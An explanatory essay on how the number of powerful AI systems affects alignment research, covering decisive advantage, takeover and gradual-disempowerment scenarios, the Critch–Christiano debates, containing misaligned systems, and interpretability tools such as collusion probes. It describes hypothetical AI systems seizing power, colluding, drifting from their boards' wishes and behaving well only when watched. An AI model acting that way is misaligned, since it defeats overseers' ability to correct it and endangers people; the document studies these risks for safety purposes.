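# Alignment research that keeps its value whether one or many powerful AI systems exist

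## How the number of powerful AI systems changes what alignment research is worth

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as some person, institution or society wants them to. Most of its methods work on one system at a time. For example, a researcher might train a model to be honest, look inside it for signs of deception, or test whether it will let people switch it off. How much protection these methods provide depends partly on how many powerful systems there will be, which nobody knows. One AI system, or one group controlling many, may become more powerful than everyone else combined. Or several systems may develop alongside each other, with none able to control the rest. A method that would make a single dominant system safe could do very little when there are many rival systems, and research on how AI systems might bargain with each other looks pointless if there will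 only ever be one.

### One dominant system or several

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) asked how an AI project might reach that position. The key step is gaining what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A reader gives this wording in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion thread from an online reading group on the book.

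That is a demanding standard, and people disagree about what would meet it. One member of the group suggested that the United States might have had such an advantage just after the Second World War if it had used its few atomic bombs without restraint. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its army and most of its manufacturing. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found that hard.

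Bostrom calls the alternative a multipolar scenario. *Superintelligence 17*, Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, defines this as "a situation where no single agent takes over the world". Forecasting such a world also requires information about how the agents interact. This matters a lot for alignment, because even if we fully knew each system's goals, we still wouldn't know what would happen when the systems interacted.

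A unipolar scenario is a future in which one AI system, or one group controlling such systems, has decisive power over all others. In a multipolar scenario, several AI systems or their controllers hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. In practice, writers use these terms more loosely. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences in *The Polarity Problem*, while *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts nations.

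### Developers, model families, copies and controllers

Suppose one company trains one model and runs a million copies of it. There is then one developer (an organisation that trains models), one model family (models that share their training and so probably share their flaws) and a million running copies, each working on its own task. The number of controllers, the people or organisations whose orders the copies follow, depends on what the company does with the model. If it keeps every copy on its own research, there is one controller. If it rents the copies out, there may be thousands, and two copies of the same model can end up on opposite sides of a price negotiation. If it publishes the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), anyone with enough hardware becomes a controller, and the company cannot undo the release.

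So the same world can look unipolar to someone counting developers and multipolar to someone counting controllers. Bostrom recognized early on that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It may not even be clear how many copies of an AI there are. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes AIs copying themselves until the available energy limits them, and notes that they need not be completely separate minds.

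Which count to use depends on the harm in question. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a thought experiment in which each new artificial general intelligence has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single dominant system would therefore probably not share them, whereas about a tenth of the systems in a large population would. They tentatively prefer the large population, but concede that humans could become civilian casualties if the systems fought for long.

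Suppose there are ten AI systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The probability that at least one is aligned is about 65%, and the probability that all ten are is one in ten billion. Ten systems are therefore much better than one if humanity mainly needs an aligned ally, and much worse if any single misaligned system can ruin everything. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. For flaws that come from training, a million copies of one model are closer to one independent chance than to a million, so the number of model families matters more than the number of copies.

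### Who delegates to whom

Single-agent alignment means getting one AI system to try to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation the system acts for. An aligned system can still fail through incompetence, and it can harm outsiders if its principal wants that or doesn't care.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, treat the relationship as delegation and sort it by number, humans first:

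- Single/single: one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system, as when a doctor has an assistant draft letters.
- Single/multi: one stakeholder delegates to several systems, such as a firm with a fleet of coding agents.
- Multi/single: several stakeholders share one system. Think of a coalition government whose parties all rely on the same adviser.
- Multi/multi: several stakeholders delegate to several systems, as competing traders do on a stock exchange.

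An institution can count as a "single" stakeholder here if it is unified enough for the system to treat it like one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution is that unified. They also say it is sometimes useful to count a group of interacting systems as one composite system.

Critch and Krueger object that most technical safety research had concentrated on single/single delegation, which they do not expect to last. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and other research groups have strong reasons to replicate what they see. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. It depends on incentives, though, and a developer with a decisive advantage could refuse to sell and stop imitators, so the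 thesis is most convincing where leads are short.

People might cope with multi/multi delegation through ordinary politics. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a counterexample, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and produced one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. Whether researchers must align a single system first in every scenario is a separate dispute.

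### Three questions to ask of a method

A research agenda is a sustained programme of work on one kind of method or problem. One can assess an agenda's value in either scenario by asking whether the method still works, whether it still addresses the cause of harm, and who must adopt it.

Suppose an invented method, "ask-first training", makes a model request its principal's approval before any step it cannot undo, and works perfectly in the laboratory.

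In a unipolar scenario the obvious danger is that the dominant system does something irreversible that its principal never wanted. Ask-first training stops the system at exactly that point, and only one developer has to use it. (It gives no protection against a principal who approves terrible things, which is a real gap when the principal is about to run the world.)

Suppose two rival states each put an AI system in charge of moving troops. Each system asks its government before every deployment, and each government says yes in response to what the other side has just done. The method works as designed and every approval is genuine, but the approved deployments may still lead to war. Ask-first training passes the first question but fails the second, because the harm comes from the interaction between two obedient systems.

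The answer to the third question is also bad. Asking takes time, so a state that drops the method can move faster than one that keeps it, and the states that keep it always have a reason to stop. In this world, a safety method's value depends on adoption, meaning the share of powerful systems to which developers actually apply it. Nine adopters out of ten would help a good deal if the damage grows with the number of unsafe systems, but hardly at all if one unsafe system is enough to do the full damage.

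Even the first question can get harder as the number of systems grows. Thousands of systems could send more requests than anyone can read, and a hostile system might learn to make an irreversible step look harmless to the model taking it. A laboratory test on one model would miss both problems.

### How many systems matter in late 2026

At the end of 2026, AI has several leading developers and no dominant one. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A review of 2025 in Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, listed four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service. The market for open-weight models, which anyone can download, was far more crowded.

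The leading models are close in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on a widely used capability index and open-weight models held the next four. The best open model trailed the leader by three points, so the four closed models were within three points of each other.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts index scores into time, because points on an index are hard to interpret. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a public closed model had matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already matched 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1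 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95.

Three months is probably too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap of six to seven months in hacking skills. That lag may be more relevant here, since one of the likelier ways a leading system could disable its rivals is by breaking into their computers. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which pooled 17 benchmarks sometime after DeepSeek-R1's release, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, where developers cannot tune their models to the questions.

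According to a summary of Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert is surprised that the gap between open and closed models is not growing, because he expected the closed labs' far greater computing power for training and research to widen it. In the post itself, he suggests that closed labs could still widen the gap by training directly on feedback from their users.

### Whether a small lead could become dominance

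Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of when a lead of a given length is enough. The first powerful system starts to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals. The second begins later and prepares a defence. The first wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

A unipolar outcome is practically certain when the average lag is 60 time units, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3. Its probability falls to about 0.3% when the lag is 15 and an attack takes 30. The model assumes that the leader wants to attack. If the leader does, and lags are around three months, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether an attack would take weeks or years. No developer today could attempt one, so the current lag is weak evidence about the outcome until systems become much more powerful.

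The main argument for expecting a unipolar world is that AI research done by AI could bring one about quickly. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) sets out this argument in detail. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, a company can run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These researchers improve the software (algorithms, training methods and data), which produces better automated researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. Diminishing returns slow this loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Progress therefore accelerates only if software improves faster than the research effort needed to keep improving it grows. Eth and Davidson conclude from historical data that it probably does, in which case the first company to automate its research could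 have dramatically better AI within months. If progress ran three to six times faster than before, a three-month lead would equal nine to eighteen months of progress at the old pace.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, simulates what could follow. In each 20-year run, one of two competing economic blocs has a head start of 3 to 24 months. The blocs returned to parity in about a fifth of runs, whatever the head start. With a three-month head start, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% to 46% of runs, depending on how fast capital adjusts. With a 24-month head start, it did so in 58% to 62% of runs.

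I would not read these as odds.

Runs in which a technology lead feeds its own growth produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Sytsma draws the parameter for that feedback evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so five runs in eight start with a self-reinforcing lead. The model also compares blocs, not companies, and assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and always works as intended. Its more useful result is that a longer head start made the eventual gap larger but hardly changed whether a gap opened at all, which depended on the strength of the feedback. Even with a self-reinforcing lead, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to open.

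The main argument against this is that something other than the supply of researchers will hold progress back, and that rivals will catch up in the meantime. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts compared several versions of this argument. In one, AI automates only some research tasks and the rest set the pace. If AI made 80% of the work instantaneous and the other 20% took as long as ever, research would go only five times faster. In another, AI does nearly all the research, but each round of improvement is too small to power the next. Computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train a new model are obvious candidates for the bottleneck. Eth and Davidson accept that both would slow progress, but reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs cheaper in the past and could continue to do so.

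An economically dominant firm would also face a political obstacle. In Grace's 2014 thread, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such a firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking everyone else's. That seems right if the firm rises slowly enough for governments to notice.

The short lags of the past two years are weaker evidence that rivals catch up than they appear to be, because no company had fully automated its research in that period. They cannot show what happens after one does. A rival can also match the leader's model without matching its income or hardware, a distinction made in the companion post to Sytsma's report in connection with DeepSeek-R1. The workshop participants did not agree on whether progress would accelerate or level off, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question in advance, because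 each side can explain away the other's evidence. They also warn that companies may keep their best models in-house for longer as research speeds up. Raschka's method compares only public models, so it could keep showing a three-month gap while the real gap grew.

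## Must a single system be aligned first in every scenario?

Nobody can say whether one AI system will come to dominate, so it would help to find research that is useful either way. The usual candidate is single-agent alignment, which means getting one system to do what its principal wants. A world with one powerful system needs this, and a world with ten seems to need it for each of them. This may suggest that researchers should solve the problem for one system first and leave the rest for later.

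That view combines three claims: that no scenario goes well without single-agent alignment (necessity), that things will go well once developers have it (sufficiency), and that the next researcher or the next million dollars should go to it (priority). People often argue for necessity and then assume the other two, but neither follows. Every car needs working brakes, but cars with perfect brakes still crash at a junction where nobody knows who goes first, so brakes aren't sufficient for safe roads. And if manufacturers already fit good brakes because nobody would buy a car without them, a city with money to spend on road safety should probably buy traffic lights.

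### What "aligned" means here

How plausible each claim is depends on how alignment is defined. The usual definition comes from Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. This covers the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano counts an assistant as aligned if it buys apples because it thinks its owner likes them, although the owner prefers oranges. An aligned system could even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

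Christiano deliberately kept the definition narrow because he thought the problems it leaves out were much less urgent and would probably need different techniques. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, his usual example of misalignment was a system that wants lots of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

A narrow definition of alignment requires less of a system, which makes it easier to defend the claim that alignment is necessary but harder to defend the claim that it is sufficient. Two systems that are aligned in Christiano's sense could still blunder into a war through bad judgement.

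### Why every scenario seems to need it

The unipolar case is simple. If the dominant system has the wrong goals, nobody outside it is strong enough to correct it.

With several systems the argument is less direct, and it depends on the fact that agreements between principals only work if their systems carry them out. Suppose two governments want to limit their military drones, and each has an AI system running its air force. If one of those systems ignores its government, that government can't keep its promise, even if the promise was sincere. The other government can foresee this, so it has little reason to sign.

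Even if misaligned systems hold each other in check, as rival states sometimes do, humans may not be safe, because a balance of power protects the parties to it and humans may not be among them. Andrew Critch gives an example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a collection of fictional scenarios. In one, three automated organisations that are covering the Earth with factories divide the planet into three sectors to avoid fighting. Humans still die out, because the factories use up the farmland, water and oxygen.

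Alignment might also make the other problems easier. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued against Critch that people with aligned systems could ask those systems to work out how to cooperate. Alignment would then be the first step even for someone who thinks cooperation is the harder problem. This would work only if the aligned systems arrive in time and their principals ask them for that help.

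### Harm that no single system causes

In Critch's main story, the Production Web, software companies release management assistants that can run a business better than its managers do. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so nearly all firms automate. The most automated firms trade mostly with each other because they can negotiate faster, and eventually they need nothing from anyone outside the network. Goods are plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the firms. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure, they depend on the network too much to stop it, and it gradually destroys what they need to live.

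Critch then varies the story. In one version, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks and regulators adapt and demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose importance. The ending stays the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a window, he soon catches up, and it doesn't matter who is at the front. It may even be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing only his.

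Critch argues by analogy that aligning or shutting down particular systems may not be enough to stop such a process. He suggests two remedies, giving every system a strong preference against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure. He calls both remedies "arguably necessary", so he accepts at least a version of the claim that aligning individual systems is necessary, but rejects the claim that it is sufficient.

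Christiano replied that the story works only because its systems are misaligned. Critch describes the firms' real objectives as opaque products of training that rewarded productive business practices, which sounds like an ordinary alignment failure. An aligned firm would also automate, trade and grow as fast as it could, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders. If food and oxygen were running out, its AI chief executive would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Christiano asked which decision by an aligned system leads to the disaster.

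Critch offered a scenario in which an AI chief executive at first checks in with its board regularly. The board finds that the meetings slow the company down, so it tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this. Critch considers the system highly aligned because it is following an instruction it openly warned against, but for Christiano, keeping people happy day to day while drifting from what they really want is a textbook case of misalignment.

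This disagreement is partly about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that small shortfalls compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The factual part is how much human time it takes to keep a fast, capable system aligned. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the board is trading away alignment that would take little work to keep for a competitive edge, and an agreement between boards could fix that. If it takes as much work as training the system did, the boards don't yet have an aligned system to give up.

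They also disagreed about how much owners would lose by caring about humans in a competitive economy. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the more generous owner's share would have fallen by about half. In the simplest model, where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is nearer a third. Either loss is small over such a large expansion. Critch thought the early advantage of ignoring human values would be larger. He described a faction inside one culture that favours efficiency over everything else, but too subtly to alarm anyone. Its culture pulls ahead, and the rival culture copies the faction to keep up.

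The researcher Carl Shulman sided with Christiano. He argued that a few governments control much of the world economy and already regulate companies over far smaller dangers than extinction. If AI advisers were honest enough to warn these governments, their leaders would have a strong personal interest in stopping the process, which he thought would be more like avoiding nuclear war than like agreeing on climate policy. Critch was less confident. He estimated a 10% or greater chance that a race to the bottom between cultures ends in human extinction this century, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

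Christiano's argument about the Production Web is stronger than Critch's. In the story as Critch wrote it, misaligned systems survive because of competition. That is a good reason to worry about competition, but it doesn't show that aligned systems would produce the same ending.

Critch's shorter story, Flash War, is harder to dismiss. Two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons, and each promises total retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. Everyone dies, both in the version where retaliation is automatic and in the one where human officers carry it out because those are their orders. The false alarm comes from a mistake rather than a bad motive, so the system could be perfectly aligned by Christiano's 2018 definition. Better detectors would help, but so would ending the policy of total retaliation for any apparent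 attack.

Shulman doubted a similar scenario, in which well-meaning AI systems make hair-trigger military commitments. He thought a system good enough to be given that job should be able to predict how badly such commitments could end. His argument depends on leaders judging the system's competence correctly. They might see it do well at everything else and assume it is just as good at avoiding wars.

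### Two perfectly aligned agents that both defect

The prisoner's dilemma shows more clearly why alignment isn't sufficient. Two principals, A and B, each send an aligned agent to play one round. Each agent chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B's agent cooperates | B's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
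| A's agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agent cooperates, A gets 5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. If B's agent defects, A gets 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. An agent that cares only about A's payoff should therefore defect whatever it expects B's agent to do. B's agent reasons the same way, so each principal gets 1, although both would have gotten 3 if the agents had cooperated. Neither agent misunderstood or disobeyed its principal, and aligning them more closely with their principals wouldn't change the result.

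Something outside the agents has to change. A penalty of more than 2 points for defecting would do it, because cooperation would then be the better choice whatever the other side did. Repetition can work too. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p of another, and each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Cooperating earns 3 per round. Defecting earns 5 once and then 1 per round. Cooperation is at least as good when

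3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. Rivals who expect to keep meeting can therefore manage without an enforcer, but not if a single defection could give one side a permanent lead.

Penalties and repeated play work only if the agents respond to what happens to their principals. A misaligned agent might not care if its principal is fined. So the same game that shows single-system alignment is not sufficient also gives some support to the view that it is necessary.

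Cooperation between agents can also be bad for everyone else. Imagine that two petrol stations each give an aligned agent control over prices and tell it to maximise long-run profit. If both agents learn that a price cut only provokes another, they may settle on high prices without communicating. The owners then get their 3 points each, and drivers pay more for petrol.

### Losing influence gradually

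Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower way for people to lose out even while their AI systems do as they ask. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human work and thought to function. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has an interest in keeping them productive, and one that relies on human soldiers can't carry out orders that the soldiers refuse.

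AI could remove the second reason and weaken the first. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, workers lose much of that income and have less to spend. They also have less labour to withhold in a strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare the resulting state to one funded by oil revenue. Such governments depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

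This can happen even if every AI system does what it is told. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from other states. The obvious fixes can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, for example, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient", and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% probability that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

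Gradual disempowerment may not require competition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, as Kulveit and colleagues do. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) contains an argument that a single system devoted to human welfare could also cause it. Eroding people's power to overrule it might be the system's rational strategy, because losing that power would barely lower a measure of their welfare. If that is right, gradual disempowerment is a danger in a unipolar world too, and a system could cause it by pursuing a goal that looks entirely benevolent.

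The process could also begin before AI systems can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, argues that workers will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work starts to drift from those values even though every team still includes a person.

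*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, gives the most detailed reply. The author thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few humans in charge. Even if wages disappear, income will go to the humans who own the machines unless AI systems acquire property of their own. Those owners can have an AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Only dozens of people run the leading countries and AI companies, and truthful assistants could tell them where things were heading. They would be playing a repeated game with few players, which gives cooperation its best chance. The author guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

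This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it does much less to defend the claim that alignment is sufficient. If alignment works perfectly and a few dozen people end up running the world, most of humanity has still lost its influence, and the alignment methods will have helped cause this. The author accepts that it could happen through markets and politics without anyone trying to seize power.

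The same notes also include an attempt at the strongest opposing case. In it, about 20 leading AI companies form several rival blocs, and hundreds more firms adapt their models. The AI systems aren't trying to take over, but they use some of their resources on worthless projects of their own. Using them still gives people an advantage over their neighbours. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. A minority still asks for the truth, but its share of the world shrinks. The author found this case more convincing than expected, but it relies on imperfect alignment, and the author questions whether such a halfway state could last while millions of AI systems were working on alignment research.

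Another weakness in the idea that truthful advice would save people is that an assistant can faithfully follow its principal's wish not to hear bad news. People's preferences conflict, and Christiano's definition doesn't settle which ones the system should prioritize. Members of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team have replied that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, those representatives might not be able to solve the important collective problems, for much the same reason that the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma can't solve theirs.

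*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the gradual scenarios on sociological grounds for leaving out resistance. The feedback loops in these scenarios only ever make things worse. In real societies, people organise against technologies they dislike, and the expectation of powerful AI alone could set off serious conflict before the technology arrives. That makes a smooth, unopposed slide less likely, but conflict has its own dangers. Strikes and protests also work best while employers and governments still need people, so resistance would have to come fairly early.

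### Can others contain a misaligned system?

The necessity claim also has a weak point, because institutions could perhaps get acceptable behaviour out of some misaligned AI systems, as they do with untrustworthy people. A builder may not care whether a customer's roof leaks, but a contract, an inspector and the courts can still get the customer a dry house. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* is consistent with this, since Christiano treats alignment as one approach to the wider problem of controlling AI, alongside others such as shutting a system in a secure box.

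Containing a bad system requires somebody who can detect its misbehaviour and is able and willing to stop it. In a multipolar world, those conditions might hold for one bad system among many good ones. A government with aligned AI advisers could probably find and stop a rogue system at a single company, which is part of Shulman's case for optimism. In a unipolar world, nobody can contain the system once it is dominant, although its developer might have confined it before then.

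Not every system must be aligned in every scenario, but it seems that whoever contains the misaligned ones must be both trustworthy and powerful enough to do so. As long as human institutions can do this unaided, they may not need any aligned AI. Once AI systems are too fast and capable for people to supervise, people will have to leave containment to other AI systems or rely heavily on them, and some of those systems must be aligned. If all of them are misaligned, their checks on each other may resemble the treaty between Critch's three factory-builders.

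Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions don't restrain each other automatically. A powerful but badly aligned part of society can corrupt the parts that are supposed to check it. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes for decades.

### How adoption changes the odds

The chance of avoiding catastrophe can depend heavily on other developers. Suppose an alignment method leaves each system with a 5% chance of failing, any single failure is catastrophic, and failures are independent. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern holds for others. One system has a 95% chance of being safe. The chance that ten systems are all safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If two of the ten developers skip the method and their systems each have a 30% chance of failing, that chance falls to 0.95⁸ × 0.7², or about 33%.

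| Ten systems | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All ten use the method | 60% |
| Eight use it, two skip it | 33% |
| Eight use a perfect version, two skip it | 49% |
| Eight use it, two skip it, and others stop half of all failures | 59% |
| Eight use it, two skip it, and others stop nine failures in ten | 90% |

The third row matters most for the priority claim. If researchers perfected the method, so that none of the eight adopters ever failed, the world would still have only a 49% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Persuading the two holdouts to use the existing, imperfect method would give it a 60% chance. When there is only one system, there are no holdouts to persuade, and the whole 5% risk of catastrophe comes from flaws in the method.

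If the other systems could stop half of all failures before those failures did serious damage, the chance of safety would rise from 33% to 59% without any system being better aligned. Rival systems could be an advantage in this respect. However, the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the defenders are equally effective no matter how many of them have failed.

Failures are also unlikely to be independent, even across model families, because developers copy each other's methods and train on similar data. Suppose the ten systems share a hidden flaw that has a 4% chance of making all of them fail at once, and each has just enough separate risk to bring its total chance of failure to 5%. The chance that none fail is then about 86%, compared with 60% if failures were independent, because the shared flaw makes failures more likely to happen together.

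That is good news only if one failure is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the aligned systems can contain the others unless at least six of the ten fail. If failures are independent, that happens about three times in a million. With the shared flaw, it happens at least 4% of the time, more than ten thousand times as often. The Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research organisation, points out that such a failure can also be very hard to notice, because if every agent confidently makes the same mistake, the person monitoring them sees unanimous agreement. People who rely on AI systems to check each other therefore have a strong reason to want systems with different origins, even if each one is slightly less reliable.

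### Who will pay for more alignment work

The priority claim depends on what another researcher would add, and so on what companies will do anyway. Critch's view is that commerce will pay for much of single-agent alignment. Customers want products that do what they ask, and the largest technology companies are already trying hard to provide them. He said he would change his mind if those companies stopped trying. Meanwhile, he thought a new researcher worried about extinction could do more good by working on how AI-equipped companies and countries might bargain. His advice was for newcomers, and he didn't want existing alignment researchers to switch. (His ratings of particular research areas bear on how to divide a budget.)

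Christiano drew the opposite lesson from the same stories. The companies in them are trying to align their systems and failing, so more people working on the problem would help. Better methods would also ease the competitive pressure that worries Critch. Boards give up alignment because it slows their companies, so if researchers reduced that slowdown, boards would give up less alignment and, in the arithmetic above, fewer developers would skip the method. Christiano was sceptical about most of the technical work on cooperation that Critch recommended, because he expected bargaining between aligned systems to be much like bargaining between people.

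David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, identifies a gap in the commercial argument in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable well before it is safe enough to trust. Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger". He imagines a developer who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. Nearly all of those lives are other people's, so the developer has no financial reason to count them.

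Critch expects companies to release a system once its reliability passes a threshold, which by default will reflect what each company's own stakeholders need. Companies will therefore pay to fix the failures that customers notice. They have much less reason to pay for work on rare disasters, or on systems that behave well only when somebody is checking. Those failures matter most in a unipolar world but also matter in a multipolar one, so the belief that commerce will handle alignment is a poor reason to neglect them.

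It is a better reason not to fund work that mainly makes systems more obedient and easier to sell. Critch has since warned that such advances usually speed up AI development, and that an obedient system will also help a user who wants to build something dangerous. Whether a piece of alignment research deserves more effort depends on which failures it prevents, whether a company would have paid for it anyway, and how many developers would use the result.

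## Interpretability research

Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally, as opposed to what it outputs. Of all research agendas, it most directly targets systems that behave well only when somebody is checking. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation. Anyone who has the weights can record these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

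### From activations to explanations

A probe looks for one thing that the researcher has chosen in advance. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, wanted to know which AI agents in a group were secretly working together. They recorded activations from agents they had told to collude and from honest ones, put all the numbers on a common scale, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups. The fit gives a list of weights, d, with one weight for each number in an activation. For a new activation z, the probe's score is

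s = z · d,

which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A high score means that the activation resembles a colluder's. So one activation goes in and one number comes out, which makes probes very cheap to run. But somebody has to supply labelled examples, and nobody has examples of a danger they haven't thought of.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary that it learns during training:

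x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a dictionary entry, each f is the strength of that entry, b is a constant, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual training method penalises both the reconstruction error and the total of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes the SAE to use few entries. The result is a short list of active entries, or features. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "chocolate in recipes".

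Circuit tracing shows how features lead a model from one prompt to one output word. Researchers build a stand-in for the model from features similar to an SAE's, calculate how strongly each active feature affects features in later layers and the output, and drop the weak links. The result is a graph linking the words of the prompt to the answer. To check the graph, they suppress a feature in the real model and see whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers used this approach on Claude Haiku 3.5 as it completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". By the end of the first line, the model was already representing "rabbit" as a possible rhyme for the second.

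A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), turns an activation into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy described an activation in text, and the other rebuilt the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation was to the original, the higher the reward. They tried this on the same couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, and the description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They then edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

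### The evidence against sparse autoencoders

Much of the field spent years on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they would reveal the concepts a model really uses. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, tested whether SAEs were better than simpler methods at the practical task of recognising prompts from users with harmful intentions. These included prompts disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that were absent from the training examples. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

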